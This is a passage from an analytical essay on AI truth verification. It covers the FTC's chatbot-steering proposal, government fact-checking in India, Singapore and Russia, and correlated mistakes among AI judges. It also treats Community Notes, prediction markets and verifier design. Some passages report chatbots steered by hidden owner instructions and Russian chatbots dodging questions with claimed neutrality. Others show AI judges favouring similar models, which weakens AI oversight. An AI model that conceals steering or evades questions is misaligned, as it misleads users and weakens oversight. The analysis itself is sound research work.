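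Both readings have some merit, because how much the FTC had to decide would depend on the facts of the case. The easiest case would involve a written instruction, such as the one that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If the FTC's policy had been in force, investigators could have compared that instruction with xAI's advertising without deciding whether either man spreads misinformation. xAI might have answered that an employee had acted without approval, but that would still have been a question about the company's conduct.

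A case based only on a chatbot's answers would be much harder. If a chatbot says that raising the minimum wage will eliminate few jobs, it may be following a hidden instruction, repeating the economists it learned from, or making a mistake. It may also give a different answer when asked again. PYMNTS reports that the FTC has no test for distinguishing an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Investigators would have to infer steering from how far the chatbot's answers were from accurate ones, so they would first need a view on how minimum wages affect jobs.

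FTC staff would investigate, and they can demand a company's internal documents. If the commissioners vote to bring a case, they can file it in federal court or with an administrative judge inside the agency. The commissioners hear any appeal from the administrative judge, so they would be ruling on accuracy in a case they had approved. The company can then take the case to a federal appeals court, which has to accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

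Many companies would settle before getting that far. A settlement typically puts a company under FTC supervision for years without requiring a judge to decide whether its chatbot's answers were inaccurate. Companies might also change their chatbots' answers just to avoid an investigation. According to Arnold & Porter, companies are likely to complain that terms such as "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" have no clear definitions. They could argue that this vagueness gives officials too much discretion and that choosing a model's outputs is a form of editorial judgment, which the US Constitution protects. The FTC would probably reply that misleading commercial statements have no such protection.

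The proposal is risky more because of this pressure than because of any power to declare answers false. A company worried about the current commission has an obvious reason to remove answers that sound progressive, and less reason to worry about those that sound conservative. After a change of government, a different commission could use the same statement to the opposite effect.

### India's fact-check unit

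Other governments have claimed direct power over what people say online. In April 2023, India's central government changed its rules for internet platforms so that an official fact-check unit could identify posts about "any business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading. A platform that knowingly left such a post up risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post. Platforms with millions of posts have little interest in any one of them, so they would usually find it safer to delete a flagged post, even without an order from the unit.

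A post's author had no right to be heard by the unit or to appeal to it afterwards. The government pointed out that authors could complain to the platform, then to a committee the government appointed, and could always go to court. But the post would already have disappeared, and the author would be challenging a verdict from the body that the post criticised.

The political satirist Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about it in January 2024. That March the government named the unit, which belonged to its Press Information Bureau, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. In September a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, decided against the government, and the High Court struck down the rule.

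Chandurkar found the phrase "fake, false or misleading" too vague. India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, and falsehood alone is not among them. He also saw no justification for forbidding online what a newspaper could print. Gautam Patel, who had ruled against the government in January, also objected that the government would be the judge in its own cause.

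The Press Information Bureau had been publishing fact-checks since 2019, and the ruling did not forbid them. Readers can still see when the government thinks a claim is false and compare its explanation with the post. The ruling removed only the threat to platforms, the part that could have led them to take down other people's posts.

### Singapore's correction directions

Singapore's 2019 Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act gives ministers similar power. Any minister can act against a false statement of fact that has reached people in Singapore, if the minister thinks doing so is in the public interest. The Act also treats a statement as false if it is wholly or partly misleading. Opinions are exempt, at least in principle.

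The minister usually issues a correction direction, which lets the author leave the post up but requires a notice that it contains a falsehood, with a link to the government's account of the facts. A minister can also order people to stop communicating a statement, or order platforms to post corrections or block access. An individual who disobeys a direction faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

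Anyone who wants to challenge a direction must first ask the minister to cancel it, and can then appeal to the High Court. They normally have to comply in the meantime. The court can set the direction aside if the statement was true, was not a statement of fact, or did not come from the person who received the direction, or if compliance is technically impossible. A person cannot appeal on the ground that the correction was not in the public interest.

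In December 2019, Singapore's manpower minister issued directions to the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, over its claim that a rising proportion of the country's professionals were losing their jobs. The minister relied on figures from her own ministry. When the party appealed, a judge held that the government had to prove the claim false and found that it had done so. Soon after, another judge reached the opposite conclusion about the burden of proof in a different case. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the burden falls on whoever challenges a direction, and it rejected most of the party's appeal.

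In Munich, Google had to prove its damaging claims about a private business. Singapore likewise requires critics of a ministry to prove their claims about it, but the ministry may hold the best records. An official mistake can then go uncorrected because nobody outside the government has the figures to expose it.

| | FTC proposal | India's rule | Singapore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The commission or a federal court | A unit of the central government | Any minister |
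| What they decide | Whether a company misled its customers | Whether a post about the government is false or misleading | Whether a statement of fact is false or misleading |
| What follows | An order to stop the deception, which disclosure can satisfy | The platform risks liability unless it removes the post | The author must publish a correction, or sometimes stop making the statement |
| Appeal | Federal courts | No right of appeal to the unit, but possible court action | First to the minister, then to the High Court |
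| Status | Proposed | Struck down in 2024 | In force |

### Fact-checking by the Russian state

A government can also use fact-checking to discredit other sources without issuing orders to anyone. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) brings together research and reporting on how Russia has done this. The state-backed project War on Fakes presents itself as a fact-checker, but endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Coronafake invited the public to collect news reports that contradicted official accounts, including official casualty figures. Lapsha.Media, also state-backed, lets users submit suspected fakes.

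Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name is easily confused with that of the International Fact-Checking Network, a long-standing professional body. The resemblance is useful to the state because readers who trust the international network may also trust the Russian one. Asmolov acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily measure how many people take part in the Russian projects.

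His evidence on AI models comes largely from journalists' experiments. The independent outlet Meduza found in 2025 that two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, heavily censored topics related to the war and to Chinese domestic politics. They often refused to answer, saying they were neutral or that their information stopped at a certain date. Chinese models also restricted discussion of Russian politics, and were more likely to repeat the official line. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, often said sensitive Chinese subjects were beyond its scope.

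American models have also given distorted answers to political questions in Chinese, possibly because they learn from text that Chinese censors have already filtered. If so, a state could influence a foreign chatbot without controlling the company that makes it. Asmolov calls the evidence partial, and results from a few models tested in 2025 may not hold for later ones.

There is less evidence that Russia has combined these two efforts by building censored models into its fact-checking. The head of the state news agency TASS has said the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not as proof of a working system.

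Asmolov expects authoritarian states to use AI increasingly in this way, and fears that even democracies will build national models that give conflicting accounts of basic facts. He would have AI systems show competing interpretations instead of deciding which is correct. He reports that the Russian government has begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT and Claude. If that became law and people obeyed it, Russians would find it harder to notice what the domestic chatbots leave out.

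The Russian state already acts as an arbiter of truth about its armed forces, punishing people who contradict the official account. Since March 2022, anyone who spreads what the law calls knowingly false information about the armed forces can go to prison for up to 15 years. That December, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a livestream about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. Russia's Defence Ministry denied that its troops were responsible for the killings.

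### What separates a consumer rule from an arbiter

*FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), from the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance, describes a policy the FTC has also drafted on personalised prices. A retailer might tell a customer that her price reflects a loyalty discount when it has really used data about her income. The FTC could prove this from the retailer's records without knowing what the product ought to cost. Likewise, a rule about AI steering would not require officials to judge what is true if the evidence is an instruction, a training document or some other record of what the company did. Officials come closer to being arbiters of truth each time they have to argue that a company must have deceived people because its chatbot gave the wrong answer to a disputed question.

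The remedy matters too. A company that breaks a disclosure rule can fix the violation by telling customers more, and its chatbot may keep giving the same answers. Singapore's corrections also add information, which makes them much milder than deletion. But speakers must publish the government's verdict alongside their own words, even if they still believe the government is wrong.

India's rule and Singapore's law both let officials judge claims about their own government, a defect the FTC proposal mostly avoids. Officials may be right about the unemployment figures, but they have a motive to err in the government's favor, and critics of the government have the most reason to keep quiet. An independent court can correct some of this if it examines the facts afresh and makes the government prove its case. Singapore's courts can decide whether a statement is true, but the burden of proof weakens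 this safeguard.

By these standards the FTC has proposed a consumer-protection rule, but its central term is vague and its purpose is openly political. It would be reasonable to trust the agency more if the first company it investigated had secretly steered a chatbot in the administration's favour.

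## Using several verifiers instead of one

If everyone relies on one verifier, a drug company that wants a false verdict about ulcers only has to influence that one. If five verifiers vote, it may have to influence three. The majority can also outvote a verifier that makes an honest mistake. Both benefits depend on the verifiers failing for different reasons, and AI verifiers often fail for the same reasons.

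### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose five verifiers judge each claim true or false. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If n verifiers are each right with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k verifiers out of n. For three, four and five correct verdicts out of five, the formula gives 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328. These add up to a 94 percent chance of a correct majority.

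The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, five independent verifiers who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 32 percent of the time. In 1983, most specialists were wrong about what causes ulcers, so asking more of them would have made the wrong answer look more secure.

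Now suppose that half the time all five share one judgement, perhaps because they all read the same web page. In those cases the majority is no better than a single verifier:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.87

More verifiers would not help much, since this result can never rise above 90 percent.

Shared judgements also make a unanimous verdict less reliable. When five independent verifiers agree, they are right 99.9 percent of the time. In the example with shared judgements, a unanimous verdict is right only 85 percent of the time, less often than a split verdict (91 percent), because verifiers can split only when they judge the claim separately.

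The same arithmetic applies to capture. If each verifier independently has a chance c of being under someone's control, the chance that at least one is captured is

1 − (1 − c)^n

With c at 10 percent and five verifiers, the chance that at least one is captured is 41 percent. The chance that a majority is captured is less than 1 percent, which can be calculated by replacing p with c in the first formula and adding the results for three, four and five verifiers.

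| Verifiers | Correct majority, independent | Correct majority, judgement shared half the time | At least one captured | Majority captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 94% | 87% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 98% | 89% | 61% | 0.09% |

Which capture column matters depends on how the verdicts are used. If the majority decides, the last column applies, and adding verifiers reduces the risk. If a developer can choose any one verifier, as in a market of licensed verifiers, a single captured verifier is enough to certify a bad system. If all five must approve, a single captured verifier could block every certificate. In the last two cases, adding verifiers increases the risk.

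The verifiers are also unlikely to be captured independently of one another. A government that appoints the heads of all five can capture them together, which brings the chance of a captured majority back to 10 percent.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the wrong answers of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

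Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the pattern across models is stronger evidence. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, design and size. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

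A single verifier also has this problem if it is an AI model, because it will tend to approve the mistakes it would have made. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge answers by 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and accuracy did not fully explain the difference. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model right 67 percent of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the small Qwen model got 41 percent.

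Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. Their measure excludes the agreement expected from accuracy alone, since two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must agree on most questions.

Later studies convert the overlap into an equivalent number of independent verifiers. If n verifiers have an average correlation of ρ between their mistakes, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, their effective number is

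n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the earlier example, where five verifiers share a judgement half the time, ρ is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.7. Adding verifiers can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 such questions, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of this shortfall. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

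"Right" in that study meant agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so on ambiguous sentences the models may have shared a defensible reading rather than a mistake. That explanation works less well for Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who used newer models and had them pick the better of two answers to a prompt. This is how several panels did on the same 400 pairs:

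| Panel | Average accuracy | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models, all from rival companies, made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Leading models from different companies shared about as many mistakes as different versions of Gemini did. The cause is unknown. Hossain and colleagues tried one common kind of training on small models, and it slightly reduced the correlation between their mistakes.

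Adding five much weaker models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of verifiers and made the majority vote slightly more accurate, because the weak models made different mistakes. The three leading models alone still did best on this test, but the mixed panel did best on a second test. Greater independence therefore helps only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much, since verifiers that guessed at random would also be fully independent.

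All these models judged without searching for evidence. Searching might reduce the mistakes that verifiers share if they consult different sources, or increase them if they read the same false article. Either way, a certificate that five AI verifiers agreed means little without an estimate of how often all five are wrong together.

### Community Notes and agreement between opponents

The Community Notes rule, that a note needs support from raters who usually disagree, is one way of dealing with correlated judgements.

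X, then called Twitter, began with a simpler rule, which showed a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful". A coordinated group could exploit that by rating its own side's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generously this user rates. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The system uses i_n, the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, as the note's score.

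The software receives no information about anyone's politics. It starts with arbitrary viewpoints and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings people have given. Users who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. The software also penalises large values, which keeps a note with only a few ratings from getting an extreme score.

An invented example shows the difference between the two rules. Suppose μ is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and left-wing users are at −1 and right-wing users at +1. Each note gets 100 ratings, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The example omits the penalty on large values.

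| | Ratings | Share helpful | Note's viewpoint, f_n | Score, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | All 90 left-wing users like it, all 10 right-wing users don't | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 left-wing and 40 of 50 right-wing users like it | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

The old rule would have shown A and hidden B. The new rule ranks B higher, and in this example, recruiting another thousand left-wing users to praise A would not change A's score.

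A high score still doesn't establish that a note is true. If both camps believe that stress causes ulcers, a note saying so can score very well. But some evidence suggests that the method selects informative notes. In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, the notes improved people's understanding of misleading posts about as much as journalists' fact-checks had in other research, and Twitter users who saw a note were less likely to share the post.

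X's model places viewpoints on a single line, which is a weakness. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions. The first line runs from left-wing to right-wing, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two left-wing users who disagree about health agencies may both like a note on vaccines, but their agreement counts for little in X's model.

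Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most disagreement on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, and the researchers leave open whether X should publish them.

In a 2025 simulation by Truong and others, small coordinated groups could still manipulate which notes appeared. Under the new rule, a group presumably has to make its members appear to disagree, for instance by first building up ratings on both sides.

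Because notes require agreement, most never appear, and those that do are often late. X publishes about 11 percent of them. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that successful notes took a median of 6.2 hours after being written to reach "helpful" status, and a mean of 21.7 hours because some took days. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that health posts waited a median of 10.4 hours for a first note, with a median of another 7.2 hours for a verdict. Almost 88 percent of the health notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

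Coverage is worst in small languages. According to *Community Notes* (2025), 5.8 percent of Polish notes reached "helpful" status, and 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no helpful notes. The main cause seems to be a shortage of raters, not the formula. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the share of Greek notes that X published rose from 7.8 to 11.7 percent, and only Hindi remained below the global rate.

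Raters are getting scarcer elsewhere too. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had generally fallen since May 2024. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that the number of notes rose by 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 percent. AI systems can write as many notes as X allows, but the method still needs people with different politics to rate them.

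### Prediction markets and token votes

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if a claim turns out to be true. If a contract costs 30 cents, a trader with good reason to think the claim is 60 percent likely will profit on average by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, so the price serves as a rough estimate of the claim's probability. In a market, unlike on a panel, people who are willing to bet the most have the most influence, and those who are often wrong lose money.

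Somebody still has to decide whether the claim came true. Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on a blockchain, uses a system called UMA to do this for many of its contracts. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. If nobody objects within a short period, the proposal stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's tokens vote on the outcome, and those who commit more tokens get more votes. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side lose a small part of their tokens.

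In March 2025 this process went wrong over a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. Users had traded about $7 million on it. The two governments were still negotiating and had signed nothing, but UMA's voters settled the contract as "yes". Polymarket told users that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds, saying the market itself had not failed. Ukraine and the United States signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the contract's deadline.

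People who examined the public voting records reported that one holder had cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. In a simple majority vote, someone with a quarter of the votes needs only a third of the remaining votes to win. It isn't clear that this holder had bet on the outcome or meant to cheat. Officials had been saying that a deal was close, and "agree" can mean less than "sign". The holder may also have just tried to vote with the winning side, since UMA pays voters who do.

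That last possibility is the most troubling for anyone who wants to use token votes as a verifier. If you expect everyone else to vote "yes", you earn more by voting "yes" too, even if the true answer is "no". The system works as long as voters expect each other to report the facts. Once they expect something else, honest voters lose money, and so do the traders who priced the contract correctly.

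Supporters of token voting reply that an attack costs more than it earns, because a large holder who corrupts a vote lowers the value of their own tokens. That may be enough to protect a $7 million contract. But a government that wants a particular verdict on its own conduct isn't seeking a profit, and could accept the loss as the price of cheap propaganda.

### Networks of AI verifiers

Some researchers want to build verifiers in the same way, as open networks in which strangers are paid to check AI output. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, offer one of the most detailed designs. It checks the reasoning an AI system writes out, as well as its final answer, in these steps:

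1. Software splits the reasoning into small segments, from the overall goal down to single calculations.
2. Simple calculations go to ordinary programs, most other segments to language models, and the hardest to people. No auditor sees the whole text, which protects the developer's secrets.
3. Each auditor submits a scrambled vote and reveals it only after everyone has voted, so auditors cannot copy each other.
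4. A segment passes if about two thirds of its auditors approve it, and the whole text passes if enough of its segments do, with some counting more than others.
5. A blockchain records the verdicts. Auditors have to put down money in advance. They earn a reward for voting with the consensus and risk a penalty for voting against it.

In one worked example, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and loses 8 for an incorrect one if penalised. An honest auditor who is wrong 30 percent of the time gains at least 3 units per segment on average, while a malicious one loses 4. The paper estimates that a malicious auditor's chance of breaking even after a day is below 1 in 10^27.

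The calculation counts a vote as correct if it matches the consensus, even when the consensus is wrong. The penalties meant to make attacks unprofitable would therefore also fall on a correct dissenter. If such a network had judged claims about ulcers in 1983, it would have treated Barry Marshall as a malicious auditor. His reputation would have fallen each time he voted that bacteria cause ulcers, until he was losing 4 units a vote.

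The guarantees also assume that auditors make independent mistakes and that fewer than a third are hostile. Huang, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that several language models may make the same mistake and suggest using different model families, but the studies above found that this often helps little. Even if mistakes are independent, the vote can be unreliable. Suppose five people audit a segment, with a 10 percent chance that each is hostile and a 30 percent chance that an honest one is wrong. Each then votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the rules require four correct votes. Under the paper's formula, a valid segment passes only 39 percent of the time. The paper prints a much higher figure for this example, which the formula doesn't produce.

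The tests are much more modest than the guarantees. An earlier paper on the system, *TRUST* (2025), used 200 samples of reasoning with known errors and fairly small models as auditors. TRUST judged 72.4 percent of the samples correctly, compared with 68.7 percent for a simple majority vote of the same kind of models and 67.7 percent for the best single model. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the votes to simulate corruption, TRUST scored 63.4 percent and the majority vote scored 61.4 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Real attackers would concentrate their votes on the verdicts they cared about instead of flipping votes at random.

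In another test, 15 doctoral students helped audit ten school maths problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, TRUST scored 0.89 and the students alone 0.77, but TRUST fell to 0.40 when the software split the reasoning more crudely. In a third test, TRUST got 34 percent right and a single model got 61 percent, although that model was strongly biased towards its own reasoning. These results suggest that splitting reasoning well can help. They provide almost no evidence on whether paying strangers keeps a network honest, because no auditor in these tests had anything to gain from a false verdict.

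Other projects use similar technology for narrower purposes. *VeriLLM* (2025) lets outsiders check that a network ran the model it claimed to run, at about 1 percent extra cost. This could expose a provider who secretly substituted a cheaper model, but a correctly run model can still say false things. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), a pilot with a few questions, proposes a blockchain to prove that models judged each other's answers without knowing whose they were. A tamper-proof record shows how everyone voted, but not whether the votes were right.

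### Questions that reality does not settle

One critic of *Truthful AI* objected that decentralised methods do well only where results can be checked quickly. The minerals contract is a partial test of this objection. The question had a public answer within days, but a decentralised method still got it wrong, which is a worse result than the critic might have expected.

Software differs from that contract because a vote can't make a broken program work. If a programmer claims that a change fixes a bug, anyone can run the code to check. A quick test protects a verdict only if people can run it themselves and the verdict must change when the result contradicts it. UMA's voters and the losing traders could all read that nothing had been signed, but that didn't help the traders.

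The objection is stronger for slow questions. Imagine a 1983 contract that would pay $1 in ten years if bacteria turned out to cause most ulcers. At 5 percent interest, a dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today, so even a trader who was certain of the answer would not pay more than that unless the market paid interest on the money. Someone would also have to settle the contract, probably by asking a medical panel, so traders would be forecasting what that panel would say in 1993. Their forecasts could be useful, since they might have drawn attention to Marshall's evidence earlier, but the market would still depend on an official body.

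Wikipedia and academia have long dealt with disputed questions, and ones that take a long time to settle, without a single authority, but critics accuse both of political bias. A 2018 study by the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu gives the accusation some support. It compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on US politics and found that Wikipedia's leaned further towards the Democrats than *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s. Academia's reliability is also open to question. In 2015, a large group of psychologists reported the results of repeating 100 published experiments. Only 36 percent of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals.

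A shared political outlook correlates editors' errors, as any other shared bias does. A thousand editors who miss the same things catch only as many errors as a few independent ones would, and recruiting a thousand more from the same circles changes little. The number of people who checked a claim is therefore a weak defence of it when those people resemble each other.

But there was some correction in both examples. The gap between the two encyclopedias was smaller for the most revised Wikipedia articles, and psychologists themselves exposed the failures in psychology. Outsiders could read the articles and repeat the experiments, and nobody needed permission to publish an unwelcome result. Bias in a decentralised body is a reason to prefer another body only if the alternative is less biased or easier to correct, and a small appointed panel may well be neither.

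### When each camp has its own verifier

Having several verifiers helps a reader who sees all of their verdicts. If people instead choose the verifier that usually agrees with them, each person still relies on a single verifier, and that verifier has a reason to please its customers.

A rough calculation shows what is gained and lost. Suppose there are 100 politically charged claims, and half of the correct verdicts would be unwelcome to the left and half to the right. Each camp has a verifier that judges 90 percent of the claims correctly when the truth suits its camp, but only 50 percent when it doesn't. Both are therefore right about 70 of the 100. Compare them with one national verifier that is also right about 70:

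| | One verifier for everyone | One verifier for each camp |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts per reader | 70 | 70 |
| Claims on which everyone hears the truth | 70 | 45 |
| Claims on which everyone hears the same mistake | 30 | 5 |
| Claims on which the camps hear opposite verdicts | 0 | 50 |

If there is only one verifier, all 30 of its mistakes go unchallenged. Adding a second reduces that number to five, but the two camps then disagree about half the claims, and people who disagree about what has happened struggle to debate what to do. A journalist or judge who compares the two verifiers would much prefer having both, because each disagreement marks a claim worth investigating. Someone who never looks at the other side's verifier gets the disadvantages without this benefit.

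States can divide people more thoroughly than political camps do. A government can promote its own fact-checking network, as Russia's has, and restrict access to foreign ones. The world would then have dozens of verifiers while most people could consult only one. The earlier arithmetic should count only the independent verifiers that a given reader can use.

Community Notes is one attempt to avoid both a single authority and separate truths for each camp. Everyone on X sees the same notes, and neither camp can publish one alone. This preserves a set of shared facts by leaving most disputed claims without a note. That is tolerable for labels on posts but not for a chatbot, which has to say something when a user asks. The chatbot could at least tell the user that the verifiers disagree and what evidence each relies on.

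AI verifiers currently seem more at risk of sameness than of fragmentation. Even Grok and Perplexity, which appeal to different parties, seldom flatly contradict each other. Leading models from rival companies share many of the same mistakes. Five verification companies that used these models could look like a healthy market but still behave much like a single verifier.

This could change quickly if governments or owners began steering their models, which takes little more than a few lines of instructions. The models' verdicts would then differ more, and the models would look more independent by the formula for effective number. But disagreement caused by steering is less useful than disagreement caused by different evidence, because more evidence cannot resolve it.

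## Rules that limit a verifier's power

Five verifiers that make the same mistakes are little safer than one, so the rules each verifier follows matter too. These rules can limit what a verdict claims, and determine who can overturn it and who chooses and pays the people who reach it. Each rule has a drawback, usually delay or expense, and sometimes the loss of the clear answer a reader wanted.

### Graded verdicts and "undecided"

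A verifier that must call every claim true or false has to guess when the evidence is weak, and readers can't tell its guesses from its well-founded verdicts. Graded verdicts avoid this problem by letting the verifier use labels such as supported, probably right, undecided, probably wrong and contradicted, or give a probability.

The more harm a mistake would do, the surer a verifier should be before it gives a verdict. Suppose a wrong verdict does 10 units of harm, and "undecided" does 2 because readers have to look elsewhere. A verdict with a 20 percent chance of being wrong also does 2 units of harm on average, so the verifier should give one only if the chance of being wrong is below 20 percent. For a claim about a drug dose, where a wrong verdict might do 100 units of harm and "undecided" still does 2, that chance should be below 2 percent.

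Allowing a verifier to leave hard claims undecided can prevent many wrong verdicts. Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, 60 easy and 40 hard, and would get 2 percent of the easy ones and 35 percent of the hard ones wrong. It would issue about 15 wrong verdicts if it had to decide every claim, but about one if it left the hard ones undecided.

The drawback is that readers get no answer to 40 questions, probably including the ones they most wanted answered. A captured verifier could also abuse the option by calling a well-documented scandal "undecided". Publishing the share of undecided verdicts on each subject would make this abuse easier to notice. An undecided verdict should also carry no penalty, or developers will treat it as a verdict of "false".

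### Publishing the evidence

A verdict is hard to criticize when nobody else can see the evidence for it, whether or not the verdict is right. Evans and colleagues want the AI system under evaluation, and the people behind it, to be able to present evidence for a disputed statement. In at least some cases, they also want the evaluators to explain in detail how they reached their decision and publish as much of the exchange as possible.

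Published reasons would have helped Barry Marshall in the imaginary 1983 case about ulcers. He could have seen that the evaluators relied on textbooks and had never looked at his bacterial cultures, so he would have known what to send them. Without the reasons, he could only have complained that they were wrong.

Explaining a verdict takes time, and some of the evidence may be private, such as a user's conversation with a chatbot about an illness. Developers can also learn from detailed reasons what evaluators look for, which helps both those who want to be accurate and those who only want to pass. The verifier can limit this kind of gaming by keeping future test questions secret, but if it withheld its reasons too, it would lose the benefit of explaining its verdicts.

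### Dissent with caveats

Even a careful verifier will sometimes endorse a mistaken consensus, so Evans and colleagues see a strong case for letting AI systems make *any* statement if they do so with suitable caution. Their example is a system that says "It seems to me that the Earth is flat" and adds that most people disagree, including almost every scientist.

Under this rule, a chatbot in 1983 could have said that, in its view, bacteria seemed the most likely cause of most ulcers, though nearly all specialists blamed stress and acid. The chatbot would have been taking a side, not just reporting what Marshall thought. Developers would not have had to train their systems to stop drawing such conclusions from the evidence.

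Being cautious here means making unconfident claims, which encourage people to consult other sources. A claim can give a probability and still be confident. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that says it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is exactly 72 percent likely to exist. This claim is confident because it implies that listeners have little reason to look elsewhere, and evaluators could fault it for a probability that was too high or too low.

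AI systems may add caveats to every answer, and people may ignore them as they ignore terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect irritation to limit this, since users will prefer systems that add caveats only when they are informative. They are more worried that a skilled deceiver could persuade some people despite the caveats. A stricter standard could require a system to state the consensus whenever it disagrees with that consensus. The caveat would also have to be accurate. For example, a system claiming that the Earth is flat could not just add that "some scientists disagree", because that would understate how widely scientists reject the claim.

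### Re-examination instead of binding precedent

A verifier that followed precedent, as courts do partly so that people can predict their rulings, would repeat its old mistakes. Evans and colleagues propose re-evaluating provisional verdicts even if no AI system has made the claim again, because a developer whose system has lost points for a claim will probably make sure the system never repeats it. They suggest that evaluators could watch prediction markets and reopen a verdict when the price moves.

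Regular re-examination can partly replace missing critics. In the toy model of ossification, the careful verifier made 50 mistakes a year, critics got 2 percent of the uncorrected mistakes fixed each year, and the number left uncorrected approached 2,500. Suppose the verifier also rechecks a random tenth of its old verdicts every year and catches half of the wrong ones among them. That raises the yearly correction rate from 2 to about 7 percent and lowers the long-run number of uncorrected mistakes to 50/0.07, or about 714.

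Rechecking will also overturn some correct verdicts. If this adds 20 mistakes a year, the long-run total becomes 70/0.07, or 1,000, still far below 2,500. But the estimate assumes that recheckers can recognise a mistake. If they read the same textbooks as the original evaluators, they may confirm the ulcer verdict every year for a decade.

Developers would also find it harder to predict what the verifier will accept. A sensible compromise is to let them rely on a verdict until it changes, so that nobody is penalized for making a statement that the verifier approved at the time.

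### Appeals, separate roles and optional use

An appeal lets someone who has noticed a mistake in a verdict force the verifier to review it. People other than the original evaluators should hear the appeal, because those who published the verdict have a reputation to protect. If the appeal succeeds, the verifier can refund a fine or restore a certificate, but it can't easily bring back customers who left in the meantime.

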